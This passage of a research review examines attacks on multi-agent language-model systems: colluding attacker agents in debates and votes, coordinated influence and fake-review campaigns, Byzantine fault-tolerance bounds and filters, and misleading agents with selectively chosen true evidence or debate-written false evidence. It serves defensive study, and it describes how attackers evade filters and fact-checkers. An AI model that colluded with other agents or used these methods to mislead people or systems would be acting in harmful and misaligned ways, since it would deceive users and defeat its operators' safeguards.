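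The vote arithmetic does not apply here either, because the groups did not vote. Each agent had a role, and one agent, the decision maker, weighed the discussion and gave the final answer. An attacker in that role could determine the answer alone, while an attacker in any other role had to influence the decision maker. The success rates do not separate these two cases.

The figures may also be hard to repeat. The results above come from groups in which every agent could read every other. A separate comparison of communication networks, apparently on DeepSeek-V3.1, tested the same arrangement and found success rates of 53.6%, 57.2% and 56.2% for the three patterns, compared with 46.4%, 42.8% and 43.8% in the table. If the model was the same, repeating the experiment changed the results by 7 to 14 points, about as much as collusion was supposed to add.

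That comparison of networks suggests that colluders can succeed with fewer connections. When the agents communicated in layers, through a central agent or over a partly connected mesh, the three patterns still succeeded on about 44% to 48% of questions. But these networks had no individual attackers to compare against, so it is unclear whether colluding helped there.

### Attackers that read each other's messages

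*Defending LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems Against Cooperative Attacks with Sentence-Level Rectification* (Luo, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to isolating the effect of coordination. Its experiments also used groups of five with two attackers and three rounds of discussion, but a majority vote decided the answer. Before each new message, an attacker reads its ally's latest one and judges how persuasive it is. The attacker endorses a strong argument to suggest a consensus, and replaces a weak one with a new argument for the same wrong answer.

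Whether or not they worked together, the two attackers in this study promoted the same preset wrong answer, which rules out two of the alternative explanations. The groups answered 400 questions from each of three sets: MMLU, CommonsenseQA and LogiQA, which tests logical reasoning. Luo and colleagues also ran their own version of the collusive attack from Tao and colleagues. The figures below are averages across the three question sets.

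| Questions the group answered correctly (%) | Independent attackers | Collusion as in Tao and colleagues | Adaptive cooperation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-Plus | 59.4 | 58.2 | 56.2 |
| GPT-5-Nano | 29.5 | 23.4 | 17.9 |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 18.1 | 18.3 | 16.9 |
| Average | 35.7 | 33.3 | 30.3 |

When attackers cooperated adaptively instead of acting independently, the groups' average accuracy fell from 35.67% to 30.33%. That is a drop of 5.34 percentage points, or about 15% in relative terms, though the paper calls it a relative drop of 5.34%. In the same experiments, the share of questions on which the group chose the attackers' answer rose from 61.4% to 67.2%.

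The effect varies widely between models. GPT-5-Nano accounts for more than 70% of the total. On LogiQA its groups fell from 18.5% correct to 6.5%, a loss of 48 questions out of 400, and on MMLU they fell from 53.5% to 39.25%. Qwen-Plus fell only from 73.75% to 72% on MMLU, a difference of seven questions that could easily be chance. GPT-3.5-Turbo's accuracy on LogiQA had little room to fall because independent attackers had already reduced it to 4.75%. With cooperating attackers it was 5%.

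Two remaining differences between cooperating and independent attackers would tend to make cooperation look more effective. The agents were connected in a tree, so most of them could read only some of the others, but a cooperating attacker always received its ally's last message. It may have gained from this extra information as well as from the decision to endorse or add an argument. It also received more instruction on how to argue than an independent attacker did. Five points is therefore better read as an upper estimate of what coordinating messages added on average in these groups, for attackers that already share a target. The gain ranged from nothing to 14 points across combinations of model and question set.

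The repeat of the earlier attack supports a low estimate of what attackers gain by coordinating. Collusion in the style of Tao and colleagues beat independent attackers by 11 to 19 points on Qwen3-32B in the original experiments, but by an average of only 2.4 points in the repeat, where the independent attackers had the same target. In three of the nine combinations, collusion did slightly worse than no coordination. This is what one would expect if the shared target produced most of the original gain, but it doesn't prove that, because the models, questions and decision rule also differed.

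### When both attackers have to act

Colluding agents can agree on an answer, but they can also use tools, such as programs that send messages or change records, and an attack may need several agents to act. *TAMAS* (Kavathekar, Jain and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark for attacks on multi-agent systems, included this case. Each system had four agents and worked in education, law, finance, healthcare or news. In the collusion tests, two agents had instructions to pursue a harmful goal together, and each had a tool for its part of the attack.

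The benchmark states the attackers' aim as a formula. Slightly simplified, they maximize

E[ 1{ M(q, O, T + Tᵉ, p + δ_C) = a_m } ].

Here M is the whole system, q is the user's request, O is what the agents observe, T is the ordinary tools, and Tᵉ is the attack tools. The agents' instructions are p, C is the set of colluding agents, and δ_C is the malicious text added to their instructions. 1{…} equals 1 if the system carries out the malicious action a_m and 0 if it does not. E averages this over many requests, so the formula is the attack's expected success rate.

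The formula does not require the agents in C to coordinate. If C has only one member, the formula is the same as the benchmark's formula for a single compromised agent. Two attackers that ignored each other and happened to bring about a_m would score as well as two that planned it. Coordination comes only from the added instructions, so measuring its effect would require a second pair of attackers with the same goal and tools but no instruction to cooperate, which *TAMAS* does not include.

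Kavathekar and colleagues tested ten models, with 50 collusion cases for each combination of model and way of organizing the agents. They counted an attack as successful only if both agents used their attack tools, and report success rates of 2% to 16%. Their detailed results for the AutoGen framework also include two settings at 0% and one at 34%. The 34% is doubtful because they report that at least one agent used its attack tool in only 20% of cases in that setting.

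Partial success was much more common than full success. When agents running on GPT-4o took turns in a fixed order, both attackers used their tools in 6% of cases, but at least one did in 48%. A plan that needs both attackers fails if either one does. Question-answering experiments don't show this disadvantage of working together, because an attacker in them can still win votes when its ally fails.

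Single agents that sabotaged the work with false or meaningless output did better, succeeding in 20% to 70% of the AutoGen cases. But any misleading output or failed task counted as a success for them, so the results don't show that one attacker is more dangerous than two. An agent that relied on persuasion alone never got the others to carry out a malicious action, with any model or arrangement. Persuading an agent to use a harmful tool may be much harder than persuading it to change its answer to a quiz question.

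### Collusion without a vote

Attackers on a social network or in an online shop need attention or sales, rather than to win a decision. *When Autonomy Goes Rogue* (Ren, Xie and colleagues, 2025) simulated both settings with 900 ordinary agents and 100 malicious ones, most of them running on the small model Qwen2.5-7B. On the social network, the malicious agents spread false news stories. In the shop, malicious buyers helped dishonest sellers with purchases and fake reviews.

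Ren and colleagues compared two ways of organizing the malicious agents. In the centralized version, a leader followed the group's progress and told the active members what to do, such as promoting posts that had received little attention. The decentralized version had no leader. Each agent could recognize its partners' posts, read the lessons they had drawn from earlier attempts and decide for itself how to help.

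The decentralized groups did more harm in both settings. Their false posts drew more likes and reposts, and their sellers made more sales and profit. These counts include only what ordinary agents did, so the attackers' support for each other did not inflate them. Ren and colleagues think that agents without a leader tried a wider range of tactics, while those under a leader came to behave alike. Converging on one answer helps attackers in a vote, but too much convergence can be a disadvantage when the aim is to reach as many users as possible.

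Both versions had the same number of attackers and a common goal, so the experiment compares two forms of coordination and can't show how either compares with none. Another test varied the number of malicious agents from 1 to 100 while holding their total activity constant. Misinformation spread more when this activity was divided among many agents than when one agent did it all. A single malicious agent even seemed to reduce the spread, possibly because its activity led the recommendation system to favour a narrow set of posts. This advantage of numbers grew more slowly as the group became larger.

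A third test is more informative about communication. When Ren and colleagues stopped the malicious agents from reading one another's lessons, the group did less harm and adapted less well to the warnings that the platform put on their posts. The agents could still recognize their partners' posts, so some coordination remained.

Orlando, Saeedi and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Coordinated Behaviors in Networked LLM Agents*, separated levels of coordination more carefully. Ten agents ran an influence campaign for a political candidate among 40 ordinary users, half of whom already leaned toward the campaign. In the first version, the ten agents shared a goal but did not know who the others were. In the second, they also knew their teammates' identities. In the third, they met every five steps to review their results and agree on a strategy.

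| | Shared goal only | Teammates known | Joint planning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reposts by ordinary users, per campaign post | 0.75 | 1.02 | 1.19 |
| Comments by ordinary users, per campaign post | 0.33 | 0.34 | 0.33 |
| Average number of posts in a chain of reposts and replies | 3.84 | 4.26 | 4.56 |
| Share of campaign agents' reposts that went to teammates | 0.82 | 0.96 | 0.94 |

Reposts by ordinary users rose by 59% from the first version to the last, and about 60% of that increase came from telling the agents who their teammates were. Once the agents knew this, they began to repeat and repost one another's messages without any plan. One agent explained a repost by saying that several teammates had already engaged with the message. An attacker could therefore get much of the benefit of coordination without giving its agents a private channel, which would leave no secret messages for an investigator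 to find.

Working together spread the campaign's messages further, but ordinary users commented no more than before, and the campaign's audience did not become more diverse. Orlando and colleagues caution that a user who adopts the campaign's hashtag does not necessarily agree with it. They ran each version only three times, and some results varied a lot between runs. The share of original posts with the hashtag rose from 42% with a shared goal to 54% with joint planning, but the 42% figure had a standard deviation of 19 points, so the increase could be due to chance.

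## How many malicious agents can a group tolerate?

Distributed computing has had an exact answer to this question since 1980, at least for groups whose honest machines follow their instructions. *The Byzantine Generals Problem* (Lamport, Shostak and Pease, 1982) explains it using generals camped around a city who communicate only by messenger and must act on one plan, although some of them are traitors. A traitor can do anything, including telling one general to attack and another to retreat. One general is the commander and sends an order to the others, who are called lieutenants. Agreement requires all loyal lieutenants to carry out the same order. Validity requires them to carry out the commander's order if the commander is loyal.

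With three generals, a single traitor makes it impossible to guarantee both agreement and validity. Suppose the commander orders Lieutenant A to attack, but Lieutenant B tells A that the order was to retreat. A can't tell whether B is lying or the commander gave them different orders, because A sees the same messages in both cases. If B is lying, validity requires A to attack, so A must always obey the order it receives directly. The same reasoning applies to B. A treacherous commander can then break agreement by ordering one lieutenant to attack and the other to retreat.

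Adding a fourth general solves the problem. The three lieutenants tell one another what order they received, and each follows the majority. If the commander is loyal and one lieutenant lies, the other two each have two true versions of the order and one false one. If the commander is the traitor, all three lieutenants are loyal and compare the same three versions, so they reach the same decision.

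In general, N participants can withstand B Byzantine ones only if N is at least 3B + 1. Lamport and colleagues prove this by contradiction. If six generals could withstand two traitors, then three generals could withstand one by each playing two of the six, since a single traitor would control only two parts. But three generals cannot withstand one traitor. The argument does not rule out seven generals, because one of the three would have to play at least three parts.

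Seven agents can therefore withstand two attackers, but withstanding three requires ten. The procedure for seven agents has three rounds. The commander sends its order to six lieutenants, each lieutenant reports it to the other five, and each of those five passes the report on to the remaining four. That makes 6 + 30 + 120 = 156 messages for one order, or 1,092 if all seven agents share their own values this way. Every honest agent then holds the same list of seven values, so any fixed rule, such as a majority vote, gives them all the same result.

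### Agreement on a wrong answer

That result can still be wrong. If all five honest agents in a group of seven answer 595, two attackers cannot outvote them. But if the honest agents split three to two, the attackers can join the smaller side and win four votes to three. Lamport and colleagues accept this because neither plan can be called bad when the loyal generals are almost evenly divided. That is reasonable for generals deciding whether to attack, but a maths question has one right answer however the honest agents split.

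Xu, Ounis and colleagues (2026), in *Certifiable Semantic Agreement Among LLM Agents*, found that malicious agents could decide a vote under their own protocol even when the group was well within the classical bound. Ten agents, two of them malicious, were judging a claim about the climate. Five honest agents considered the evidence insufficient and three thought it supported the claim. The two attackers voted with the three, creating a five-five tie, and the protocol's published tie-break rule settled it in their favour.

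Requiring the winning answer to lead by more than B votes prevents this, because B attackers cannot produce such a lead alone. With two attackers among seven agents, a 5–2 vote would count but a 4–3 vote would not. However, the group decides less often under this rule. In Xu and colleagues' tests with two attackers among ten agents, the group reached a decision on 88% to 92% of claims when the required lead was one vote, and on 64% to 72% when it was three.

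The classical bound also assumes that a traitor can misreport what others said. If the generals sign their messages and nobody can forge a signature, loyal generals can agree on a commander's order no matter how many traitors there are. But a group that must adopt any value that all its honest members propose still needs an honest majority, according to *All Byzantine Agreement Problems are Expensive* (2023). If half the agents propose 0 and half propose 1, either half could be the honest one. Under this rule, seven agents using signatures could withstand three attackers, but six agents could not.

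### Two experiments that seem to clash

In *Can AI Agents Agree?*, Berdoz, Rugli and Wattenhofer (2026) had agents running on Qwen3 models try to agree on a whole number between 0 and 50. Each honest agent started with a random number. In every round, the agents proposed numbers, gave reasons and voted on whether to stop. A game ended when two-thirds of all agents voted to stop, or after 50 rounds. It counted as a success only if all the honest agents then held the same number and one of them had started with it.

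Berdoz and colleagues first ran 600 games with no attacker, and the agents succeeded in only 41.6% of them. Qwen3-14B succeeded in 67.4% of its games and the smaller Qwen3-8B in 15.8%. Groups of four succeeded in 46.6% of games and groups of sixteen in 33.3%. The researchers then added one to four malicious agents to eight honest Qwen3-14B agents and ran 25 games for each number of attackers. Even one malicious agent made the success rate collapse. In most failed games, the honest agents ran out of time, and they rarely settled on a bad number.

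A few months earlier, Zheng, Chen and colleagues (2025) had reported in *Rethinking the Reliability of Multi-agent System* that groups of seven agents could tolerate six malicious members. The groups answered ten grade-school maths questions and ten questions from XSTest, which includes harmless questions that sound dangerous, such as how to kill someone in a video game. The table shows results with six malicious agents. The individual scores are averages over all seven agents, before and after they exchanged answers.

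| Correct answers (%) | Maths: individual agents | Maths: group | XSTest: individual agents | XSTest: group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All agents connected | 62.9 → 81.4 | 90 | 27.1 → 74.3 | 80 |
| Chain | 62.9 → 68.6 | 70 | 22.9 → 45.7 | 20 |
| Star with the honest agent at the centre | 64.3 → 87.1 | 90 | 34.3 → 94.3 | 90 |
| Star with a malicious agent at the centre | 71.4 → 74.3 | 80 | 22.9 → 34.3 | 10 |

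For comparison, Zheng and colleagues tested "traditional agents", whose answers they supplied directly. Groups of seven such agents failed completely once more than two or three were malicious. The language-model groups did much better in some networks, although each group score is based on only ten questions.

### Why the results differ

The two results conflict mostly because the studies use "malicious" to mean different things. Berdoz and colleagues instructed their attackers to prevent agreement while appearing cooperative. Zheng and colleagues gave their "malicious" agents the same helpful instructions as the honest agent, so all seven agents were honest by this report's definitions. The "malicious" agents ran on GPT-3.5-turbo and the honest agent ran on the stronger GPT-4o-mini. The researchers chose questions on which the stronger model did well and the weaker one did badly.

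The weaker agents' initial answers to the maths questions were mostly right. In the fully connected network, 44 of the 70 initial answers were correct. At most ten of these came from the honest agent, so the six "malicious" agents got at least 34 of their 60 answers right, or 57%. On XSTest, they gave mostly bad answers at first, but many improved after reading the others' answers. This suggests that one strong agent can correct several weaker ones, but the weaker agents here had no reason to resist correction.

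The definitions of success differ too. For Zheng and colleagues, a group succeeded if its final answer was right, even if some agents stayed wrong. Berdoz and colleagues required all eight honest agents to agree. That requirement would be meaningless with six of seven agents classed as malicious, because the one honest agent would have no other honest agent to agree with.

A strict success rule can reduce a group's tolerance to zero. *Byzantine Cheap Talk* (El Mir, Takáč and Lahlou, 2026) demonstrates this with a hunting game for four agents. Each agent earns 10 points if all four hunt the stag. An agent that hunts a hare earns 3 whatever the others do, and one that hunts the stag without full support earns nothing. With no attacker, all four cooperated in 77% of rounds. When one agent always promised to hunt the stag but then hunted a hare, this fell to zero, as the rules guarantee. More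 informatively, the other agents chose the stag 98% of the time in the first round but only 43% of the time in the second.

The tasks also differ in whether agents can check an answer. An agent can solve a maths problem alone, and agents that solve it correctly will agree without negotiating. In the number game, no number is better than another, so the agents need a convention for choosing one. Having checkable answers probably helped Zheng and colleagues' groups, but it does not protect a group by itself. In 2024 experiments by Amayuelas and colleagues, one persistent adversary lowered GPT-3.5 agents' scores by 20 to 30 points on questions with right answers.

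Berdoz and colleagues' number game also has an unusually strict validity rule, under which the decision must always be some honest participant's proposal. *Byzantine-Tolerant Consensus in GPU-Inspired Shared Memory* (2025) distinguishes this rule from a common, weaker one that applies only when all honest participants propose the same value. No procedure can guarantee success under the stricter rule in this game, because if nine agents announce nine different numbers, any of those numbers could be the attacker's.

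Even so, a very simple program would do well by having each agent adopt the median, or middle value, of the numbers announced in the first round. The attackers had to send every agent the same message, so all the honest agents would get the same median and agree at once. A lone attacker that always proposed 25 would supply the median in only about a quarter of games, and the other games would succeed. The language-model agents therefore collapsed more because of how they behaved than because of any theoretical limit.

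The honest agents' instructions may have contributed. One line said that all agents had to propose the same number, which a single attacker can prevent, while another required this only of honest agents. Mentioning possible attackers also lowered the success rate. With no attackers present, Qwen3-14B groups succeeded in 75.4% of games without such a warning and 59.1% with it. The voting rule made it harder to end a game as the number of attackers grew. With one attacker, six votes to stop were enough, but with three or four attackers that refused to stop, all eight honest agents had to vote to stop.

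### Discarding extreme values

In a classical defense against attacks on numerical agreement, each honest agent sorts the numbers it receives and ignores the B lowest and the B highest, where B is the maximum number of attackers. Every remaining number then lies within the range of the honest agents' numbers. If a remaining number were higher than every honest one, the B numbers discarded from the top would be at least as high, so there would have to be at least B + 1 attackers.

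In a group of seven agents, for example, five are honest and hold the numbers 20, 22, 24, 25 and 29, which average 24. Two attackers add their own numbers, and the filter drops the two lowest and two highest of the seven numbers.

| Attackers' numbers | All seven, sorted | Left after filtering | Average of all seven | Average after filtering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 49 and 50 | 20, 22, 24, 25, 29, 49, 50 | 24, 25, 29 | 31.3 | 26 |
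| 0 and 1 | 0, 1, 20, 22, 24, 25, 29 | 20, 22, 24 | 17.3 | 22 |
| 29 and 29 | 20, 22, 24, 25, 29, 29, 29 | 24, 25, 29 | 25.4 | 26 |

If the attackers send high numbers to some honest agents and low ones to others, and each honest agent adopts its filtered average, the honest agents' numbers go from between 20 and 29 to between 22 and 26. Repeating the step narrows the range further. Attackers that stay inside the honest range can still pull the result towards one end, and in that case (last row) the filter does slightly worse than a plain average.

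*Resilient Consensus in Agentic AI* (Anand and Pappas, 2026) tested this filter on a number game like that of Berdoz and colleagues. The 15 honest agents ran on Llama-3.2-3B, a small model, and saw only the previous round's numbers, without any arguments. The attackers tried to split the group by pushing some agents towards high numbers and others towards low ones. A game succeeded if all the honest agents ended with the same number, whatever it was.

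With 15 honest agents, the 3B + 1 condition holds for up to seven attackers, but agreement often failed with far fewer. In one set of games, with ten per setting, the agents agreed in 70% of games with no attacker, 10% with two and 30% with four. With six attackers, they never agreed in 30 games, whether they had 10, 20 or 30 rounds. These results are consistent with the theorem, which shows that a suitable procedure exists but does not cover agents that improvise.

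In that set of games, filtering the numbers before the agents saw them raised agreement to 100% with two or four attackers. Filtering also worked when the researchers overestimated the threat and dropped the six highest and six lowest numbers. In that test, agreement rose from 60% to 100% even with no attackers, so part of the benefit must come from showing the agents fewer and more similar numbers.

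The filter kept working with more than seven attackers. Anand and Pappas point out that the bound allows for the worst possible attacker, while their attackers chose extreme numbers, which the filter is designed to remove. Their attackers also sent the same numbers to every agent, whereas the 3B + 1 condition is necessary because attackers may tell different agents different things. The attackers did not know about the filter, and one trained against it might learn to stay inside the honest range.

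### Counting faulty and hostile agents together

*Robust Multi-Agent LLMs under Byzantine Faults* (Lee, Yun and colleagues, 2026) counts both hostile and weak agents as Byzantine, because the difference may not matter to an agent reading a wrong answer. Most of the groups tested had four strong honest agents, two weaker honest ones and one hostile one. Three of the seven agents were therefore Byzantine, one more than the classical bound allows.

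Lee and colleagues used these groups to retest a method that Zheng and colleagues had proposed after their first experiment. In one version, agents report how confident they are, adopt answers from more confident neighbours, and choose the answer with the highest average confidence. The hostile agent gave poor answers and always claimed full confidence. On 100 competition maths problems in a fully connected network, the strong agents' accuracy fell from 81% to 50%, while the weaker agents' accuracy rose from 23% to 49%. On problems from AIME 2025, a harder maths competition, every agent ended at 0%.

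Lee and colleagues instead had each agent score its neighbours' answers itself and ignore up to three that scored below its own. This adapts the numerical filter to text by using scores in place of the numbers. On the same 100 problems, the strong agents ended with 78% accuracy, and the group's majority vote was right 80% of the time.

Replacing the weaker honest agents with additional hostile ones did not lower accuracy. With one, two and three hostile agents, the fully connected group answered 83%, 87% and 93% of 30 questions correctly. The hostile agents replayed a weak model's answers, so once the other agents ignored their claimed confidence, they differed little from weak honest agents. An attacker that tailored its arguments to its readers would be a harder test.

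In another experiment, four agents running on GPT-5.6-sol faced three hostile ones on problems from HMMT, another maths competition. All four initially answered every problem correctly, so a vote before any discussion would have scored 100%. Six rounds of discussion lowered the vote's accuracy to 93.3% with the filter and to 10% with the confidence-based method.

### From numbers to arguments

Classical procedures assume that honest participants follow them exactly. Language-model agents may respond differently to the same messages, forget the rule or never settle on one, as the games without attackers show. An operator can avoid this by having ordinary software collect the votes, apply the filter and announce the result, but the software cannot control how an agent reacts to an argument.

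The theory also fixes the number of attackers in advance. In a debate among seven agents, two attackers may persuade a third, and then three agents are sending the wrong answer to the others. An attacker may also take control of other agents. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (Chu, 2026) describes how one compromised agent can pass malicious instructions through a network whose members trust each other. If outsiders can add agents to the group, they can also increase B directly.

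The 3B + 1 theorem covers any B faults, even coordinated ones, but an engineer choosing B has to estimate how many agents might fail together, which depends on whether their failures are independent. Seven agents can tolerate two faults. If each agent has a 10% chance of failing independently, more than two fail only 2.6% of the time. If they all run on the same model and always fail together, all seven fail 10% of the time. Agents that share a model and read each other's reasoning may be closer to the second case.

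Some guarantees still hold for language models because they do not depend on how the models behave. Signatures can prove who sent a message, and reliable broadcast can ensure that all agents receive the same text. A sufficiently large lead in a vote guarantees that the winner was the most popular answer among the honest agents, and the numerical filter keeps the surviving numbers within the range of the honest agents' numbers. None of this ensures that the honest agents are right, or that an attacker has not persuaded them before they vote.

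Free text has no lowest or highest value to discard. Software can turn a text into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, but agreement on long lists requires far more participants. *Byzantine Vector Consensus in Complete Graphs* (Vaidya and Garg, 2013) proves that when each participant holds a list of d numbers and the result must be a weighted average of the honest lists, a group with B attackers needs at least the larger of 3B + 1 and (d + 1)B + 1 participants. With two attackers, the minimum is seven participants for lists of two numbers, 23 for lists of ten, and 1,539 for lists of 768, a common length for representing text.

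Xu and colleagues tried a looser check, which accepted an explanation if its representation was within an angle of 0.65 radians of others that reached the same verdict. Their attackers voted with the honest majority and cited real evidence but altered the reasoning, for example by extending a conclusion to a longer period. A tenth of the honest explanations were more than 0.99 radians from the honest centre, while the median distance for each type of attack was between 0.58 and 0.85. The altered explanations did not stand out because the honest ones varied so much. All ten decisions in the test included altered reasoning.

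They conclude that no filter based on meaning can work when honest agents' explanations vary this much. Comparing the words in the explanations did better, catching 38% to 80% of the attacks while rejecting 5% of honest explanations. However, an attacker that knew about this test could copy the honest agents' vocabulary. A stricter output format also helped, making the honest explanations about twenty times more alike.

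Another approach is to have agents score the texts and to protect the scores from manipulation. *Byzantine-Robust Decentralized Coordination of LLM Agents* (Jo and Park, 2025) has evaluators rate each answer on five criteria and combines their ratings with a geometric median, the point with the smallest total distance to all the ratings. This limits the influence of dishonest evaluators as long as most evaluators are honest, but it cannot help if the honest evaluators all find the same false argument convincing.

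## Can a group be misled through its evidence or memory?

In the attacks described so far, a malicious agent had to persuade the others in conversation. An attacker can instead change the information the agents reason from, by choosing which public posts they read, leaving a false note in their shared memory, or altering the internal states that some agents pass to one another. Honest agents may then reach false conclusions on their own, even if every message they read looks sound.

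### True statements that support a false conclusion

*Lying with Truths* (Hu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) studied attackers who publish only true statements. Suppose a bakery installs a new oven on Monday and closes on Tuesday because the owner's sister is getting married. Someone who wants people to think the oven failed publishes two true posts, one about the new oven and one about the closure, and leaves out the wedding. Many readers will infer that the oven caused the closure.

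Hu and colleagues define such an attack by two conditions. The first, local truth, requires every fragment of evidence e to be true on its own:

LT(e) = 1 if and only if P(e | G\*) = 1,

where G\* is the true state of the world. The second, the global lie, requires all the fragments together, E, to make a false hypothesis H_f more probable to the reader than the true one, H_r:

GL(E, H_f) = 1 if and only if P(H_f | E) > P(H_r | E).

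In the bakery example, suppose a reader initially gives a 20% chance to a faulty oven and 80% to an unrelated cause. The reader also thinks this pair of posts would appear with probability 0.6 if the oven had failed but only 0.1 otherwise, because few people would mention an oven in connection with an unrelated closure. By Bayes' rule, the probability of a faulty oven rises to (0.2 × 0.6) / (0.2 × 0.6 + 0.8 × 0.1) = 60%. The arithmetic is correct, but the reader has assumed that nobody selected the posts to mislead. An attacker would have published the same two posts whatever the cause, so the reader should have stayed at 20%.

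To test the attack on real events, Hu and colleagues built a dataset called CoPHEME from an existing collection of Twitter rumours. It covers six news events, with 4,950 true posts as raw material and 1,090 rumours as targets. Three cooperating agents turn true material into a story, divide it into posts and put them in a suggestive order. One of them also checks that the posts are true and estimates how well they would persuade a reader. Fake accounts then publish them. The victim, an agent instructed to act as a neutral analyst, reads the posts and draws its own conclusion before it is asked whether it believes the rumour.

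In one case, the posts placed a police officer at the scene when the attack on the magazine *Charlie Hebdo* began, and later reported his death. The victim agent concluded with 92% confidence that the officer was the first person to die. Others had died before him, and none of the posts said he was the first.

On average, the attack succeeded in 74.4% of cases with proprietary models and 70.6% with open-weights models, whose parameters anyone can download. The tests covered 14 models from four families (GPT, Claude, Qwen and DeepSeek), although the paper's abstract refers to 14 model families. Success rates ranged from 42.4% for Claude 4.5 Haiku to 91.5% for the older Claude 3 Haiku.

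Hu and colleagues' evidence supports the claim that reasoning training made some small open models easier to mislead, which is narrower than their conclusion that stronger reasoning makes agents more susceptible. Among the open models, reasoning versions believed more rumours than ordinary Qwen models of the same size (79.2% against 67.1% with 7 billion parameters, and 76.8% against 71.9% with 14 billion). Asking two models to reason step by step also raised the attack's success rate, by 3.1 and 4.7 percentage points. But the second increase starts from a baseline of 77.0%, while the main results give 74.9% for the same model and event, so differences of a few points may mean little. The proprietary models showed the opposite pattern, with the attack succeeding in 85.5% of cases with GPT-4.1-nano, 72.7% with GPT-4.1-mini and 65.9% with the full GPT-4.1.

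The test probably also used fewer rumours than the dataset contains. For the rumours about Vladimir Putin's disappearance from public view in 2015, ten of the 14 success rates are multiples of 1/30. That fits a test of six rumours with five victims each, although the dataset lists 126 rumours about this event. The rates for the other events suggest that the test used about 160 rumours in total.

### What the first study did not compare

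The January experiments had no control in which agents judged the rumours without the attackers' posts. Some models might have accepted the rumours anyway, particularly as the events date from 2014 and 2015 and the rumours may have been in their training data. Some of the target rumours were unverified rather than false. Some posts also came close to stating the rumour. For example, to suggest that the Germanwings flight vanished from radar at 9:39, the attackers used posts reporting a lost radar signal and a timestamp of 9:39.

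*Language-model agents' beliefs can be manipulated via truthful evidence in open channel* (Hu, He and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up on the same dataset, describes the accepted claims as unsupported rather than false. This is a better description of what the experiment measured, because an agent that accepts a claim on inadequate evidence has made a mistake even if the claim is true.

*VisualMontage* (Hu, Wei and colleagues, 2026) includes the missing controls in a version of the attack that uses real images. It tests whether frames from 61 videos can make 12 models accept 544 claims that the full videos contradict. For example, an attacker can suggest that rescuers abandoned people by showing residents waiting and a rescue boat leaving, but omitting the evacuation in between.

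| False claims accepted (%) | Proprietary models | Open-weights models |
|---|---|---|
| No images, claim only | 0.5 | 1.9 |
| Frames from the whole video, in order | 7.6 | 9.0 |
| Frames from the whole video, shuffled | 7.9 | 8.5 |
| Attackers' selection | 61.9 | 68.7 |

The models rarely accepted the claims without the attack, so the attack caused most of the errors. It also worked on newer models, with success rates of 62.3% for GPT-6 Sol and 63.8% for Claude Sonnet 5.5. A separate model checked that the images and captions were faithful and that no single post was too persuasive, and 92.65% of the feeds passed. If only successes with those feeds are counted, the averages fall to 56.9% and 63.3%.

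Selecting and wording the material seems to matter more than ordering it. In *Lying with Truths*, the success rate on the *Charlie Hebdo* rumours fell from 77.0% to 69.7% without the agent that arranged the posts, and to 63.5% without the rounds of criticism and revision. A single agent working alone succeeded in 26.8% of cases.

This attacker is an outsider who needs only some public accounts and a victim that reads their posts. Checking each post for accuracy cannot stop the attack, because each post is accurate. Looking for unusually influential posts is not enough either. In the follow-up, Hu and colleagues found that removing the post that was most persuasive on its own lowered belief in the rumour more than removing a random one, but they saw similar patterns in invented stories whose evidence did support the conclusion. Good evidence should change a reader's mind, so a large change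 of belief does not by itself reveal manipulation. Detecting the attack requires checking whether the posts establish the connection between the events.

### Are the misled agents colluders?

*Lying with Truths* also tested whether a later decision-maker would correct the victims. In one version, five victims read the same posts and voted. In the other, a judge read the posts and the victims' reports. The later decision-makers still accepted more than 60% of the rumours, and the judge did only slightly better than the vote.

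Hu and colleagues interpret this as a cascade, in which the victims' confident reports give the rumour credibility. But the judge was given the same posts and ran on one of the models that the attack had misled directly, in 76.8% of cases, so it might have reached the same conclusion without the reports. Separating the two effects would require a judge that is given only the posts. The five votes were also not independent, because they came from five copies of one model that had been given the same selection of evidence.

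Hu and colleagues call the agents that prepare and publish the posts "explicit colluders" and the victims "implicit colluders", because the victims sincerely spread the attackers' conclusion. The second label applies "colluder" too broadly. The paper formally defines a colluder as an agent that maximizes belief in the false hypothesis, but a victim is trying to work out what happened. It has no arrangement with the attackers and gains nothing from their success. It would count as a victim under Foxabbott and colleagues' definition, in which colluders gain at their victims' expense.

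Even a definition of collusion that ignores intention should exclude a victim that reads a public post and repeats the wrong conclusion. Collusion requires coordination, and the victim is no more coordinated with the post's author than any other reader is. If such readers counted, every honest agent that passed on a mistake would be a colluder. The follow-up uses the term more carefully, for coordination among those who produce the information, and describes agents as repeating the result in good faith.

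The label suggests the wrong remedy. Removing an agent may solve the problem if the agent is malicious, but not if it was misled, because its replacement would read the same posts. An investigator looking for private messages or a shared plan among the analysts would find neither.

### Writing false evidence through debate

An attacker who is willing to lie can write the evidence instead of selecting it. *Debate to Deceive* (Huang, Liang and colleagues, 2026) used a simulated debate to write passages that mislead an automated fact-checker. One agent argues for the correct verdict on a claim and a second argues for the opposite verdict. The debate has four stages, from basic facts to a closing summary, and the second agent's summary becomes the false evidence. The first agent's role is to expose weak arguments before the fact-checker sees them.

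At each stage, the agents choose whether to appeal to logic, emotion or authority. Huang and colleagues model this choice as a game like rock-paper-scissors, in which no style beats both of the others, and the agents learn to favour styles that do well against their opponent. But in their experiments, the three styles differed by at most two percentage points when set against one another. Random choices had a success rate of 95.6%, compared with 97.9% for learned choices.

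The debate itself appears to contribute more. On 210 claims, with up to ten attempts each, an agent writing alone succeeded 18% of the time and the debating agents 80%. In the main test, which used the larger model Qwen3-32B for every role, the attack succeeded in 98.8% of 800 trials across general, health, climate and science claims.

That figure is for a very vulnerable fact-checker, which received only the claim and the false passage, with no genuine evidence or rebuttal. A system that collects several sources could do much better. The attacker could also write directly into the evidence field, whereas a real attacker would first have to get the fact-checker to find the passage. In about 23.5% of trials, the fact-checker would have given the wrong verdict even without the passage, but excluding such cases left the success rate almost unchanged, at 99.0%.

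Here, unlike in *Lying with Truths*, checking individual statements could help because the passages argue for wrong verdicts, but the fact-checker is the component meant to do that checking. One common defence, which tests whether a text has hijacked the model's instructions, blocked none of another 800 attacks. This is unsurprising because the passages contained arguments rather than commands. The attack failed 24 times across both sets of trials. In 13 cases the passage did not sway the fact-checker, and in the other 11 the attacking agent declined to argue for an obvious falsehood about health.

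### Poisoning a shared memory

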